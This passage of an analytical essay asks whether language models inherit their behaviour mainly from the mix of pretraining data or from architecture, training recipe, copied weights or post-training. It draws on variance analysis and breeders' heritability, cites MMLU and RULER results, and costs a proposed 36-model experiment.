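Models can inherit their behavior from data, though, only if the interaction between data and architecture is small. A small interaction also removes part of Lewontin's objection. He accepts that the analysis of variance can reveal how causes work in the special case where their effects add up. One corpus then has the same advantage over another whatever the architecture, although the corpus's share of the total variance still depends on the population of models. Lewontin complained that people often assume such additivity without evidence. He plotted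 the survival of fruit fly larvae with different genes at three temperatures, and many of the lines crossed. Researchers have checked this for corpora and average test scores, and the lines mostly do not cross.

Breeders use a related idea to predict the effect of selection. If $S$ is how far the selected parents exceed the average, and $R$ is how far their offspring exceed it, then

$$h^2=\frac{R}{S}$$

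Here $h^2$ counts only the part of the genetic variation that adds up from gene to gene. Choosing a corpus on small models resembles selection of this kind. If the chosen corpora beat the average by 4 points in small models and by 3 in large ones, the ratio would be 0.75. (Scores often stretch or shrink with model size, so a developer would have to put them on a common scale first.)

All these results concern scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Neither team measured refusals, flattery or cognitive biases, and DataDecide's largest models have 1 billion weights, a size at which many such traits are hard to measure. The results also don't show whether the text that makes a small model more cautious would do the same for a large one.

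### Other candidates for what models inherit

The data mixture has an advantage over the other candidates because a developer can reuse it in almost any new model. The weights of an attention layer don't fit a recurrent layer, so Merrill and colleagues had to train Olmo Hybrid from scratch, but they could give it almost the same text. Corpora also differ a good deal, and changing only the corpus changes a model's traits. Models trained on text about well-behaved AI kept most of the improvement in their choices after identical post-training. A better corpus also improves average scores across different model sizes, settings and architectures, and no other single ingredient has this much evidence behind it.

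Alternatively, models may inherit the whole training recipe, whose parts work only together. Li, Fang and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text, each with a lower and a higher learning rate (the weight decay also differed). On MMLU, filtering raised the score from 25.4 to 29.2 with the lower rate, and from 25.5 to 38.3 with the higher one. They describe the benefits of data and settings as independent, and this is roughly true of their average over 22 tests, with gains of 2.7 and 4.4 points. But on MMLU, a developer who used the filtered text with the lower rate would have got less than a third of the improvement seen with the higher rate. The two models trained on unfiltered text scored about as well as guessing, so they may have improved in ways the test could not detect.

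Small technical choices can matter too. With Olmo 3's method for adapting to long texts, Merrill and colleagues' hybrid scored 76.9 on the RULER tasks at 64,000 tokens. When they instead removed the attention layers' information about token positions, it scored 85.0. The corpus was the same, and the gain is larger than the hybrid's 6-point lead over the transformer.

A model inherits more from copied weights than from any corpus, because weights preserve even traits that arose by chance. Copied weights also affect what a model learns next, as the experiments on hidden animal preferences showed. When a company releases several updates to one base model, shared weights may well explain more of the resemblance among them than shared data does. But developers have to abandon the weights whenever they change the design or start a new base model.

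Of the competing explanations, post-training is the hardest to rank because its importance depends so much on the trait. The fine-tuning swap changed loss aversion but barely changed the framing effect, and in the shipping experiment a few later examples outweighed a large body of earlier text. If companies used similar pretraining corpora but very different post-training, most of the variation in manners and refusals between their models could come from post-training, even if pretraining had a strong effect on both.

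### When everything counts as data

Post-training examples are also data, so a defender of the data view could include them. But this would broaden the claim from the mixture of pretraining sources to everything that passes through the network. The order of the documents and the scores from a grader could then count as data. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers would also count, even though they depend on its weights and architecture. Almost any difference between two models would then be a difference in data, and no experiment could count against the view.

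Text written by an older model causes the same confusion, because data can transmit a trait without being its source. If a new model learns flattery from an old model's answers, the old model may have acquired the trait through its grader or the chance effect of its random seed.

Betker's condition that models have enough weights and training time is just as flexible, because someone can always say that a model that differs was too small or undertrained. Critics can also interpret the terms loosely, by including a network that sees only two tokens at a time. This would make architecture look all-important, even though no developer would use such a network.

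Researchers can test whether models inherit the data mixture only if they first define the mixture and specify which traits and models the claim covers. They might define the mixture as the sources in the pretraining corpus and their proportions. The claim would then be that the mixture explains more of the variance in most of those traits than architecture, post-training, their interactions or chance, and that its effects keep the same direction when the other ingredients change.

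Researchers could test the claim by pretraining two architectures on each of three corpora with three random seeds, which makes 18 models. Applying two kinds of post-training separately to each would give 36 models to test for knowledge, recall, biases and refusals. Li, Fang and colleagues put the time needed to train a transformer with 6.9 billion weights on 138 billion tokens at 3,700 hours on an H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. At the price of 2 dollars an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, 18 such runs would cost about 133,000 dollars before post-training. DataDecide used about 820,000 hours, more than twelve times as many as these runs would need, so a well-funded research group could run the experiment.
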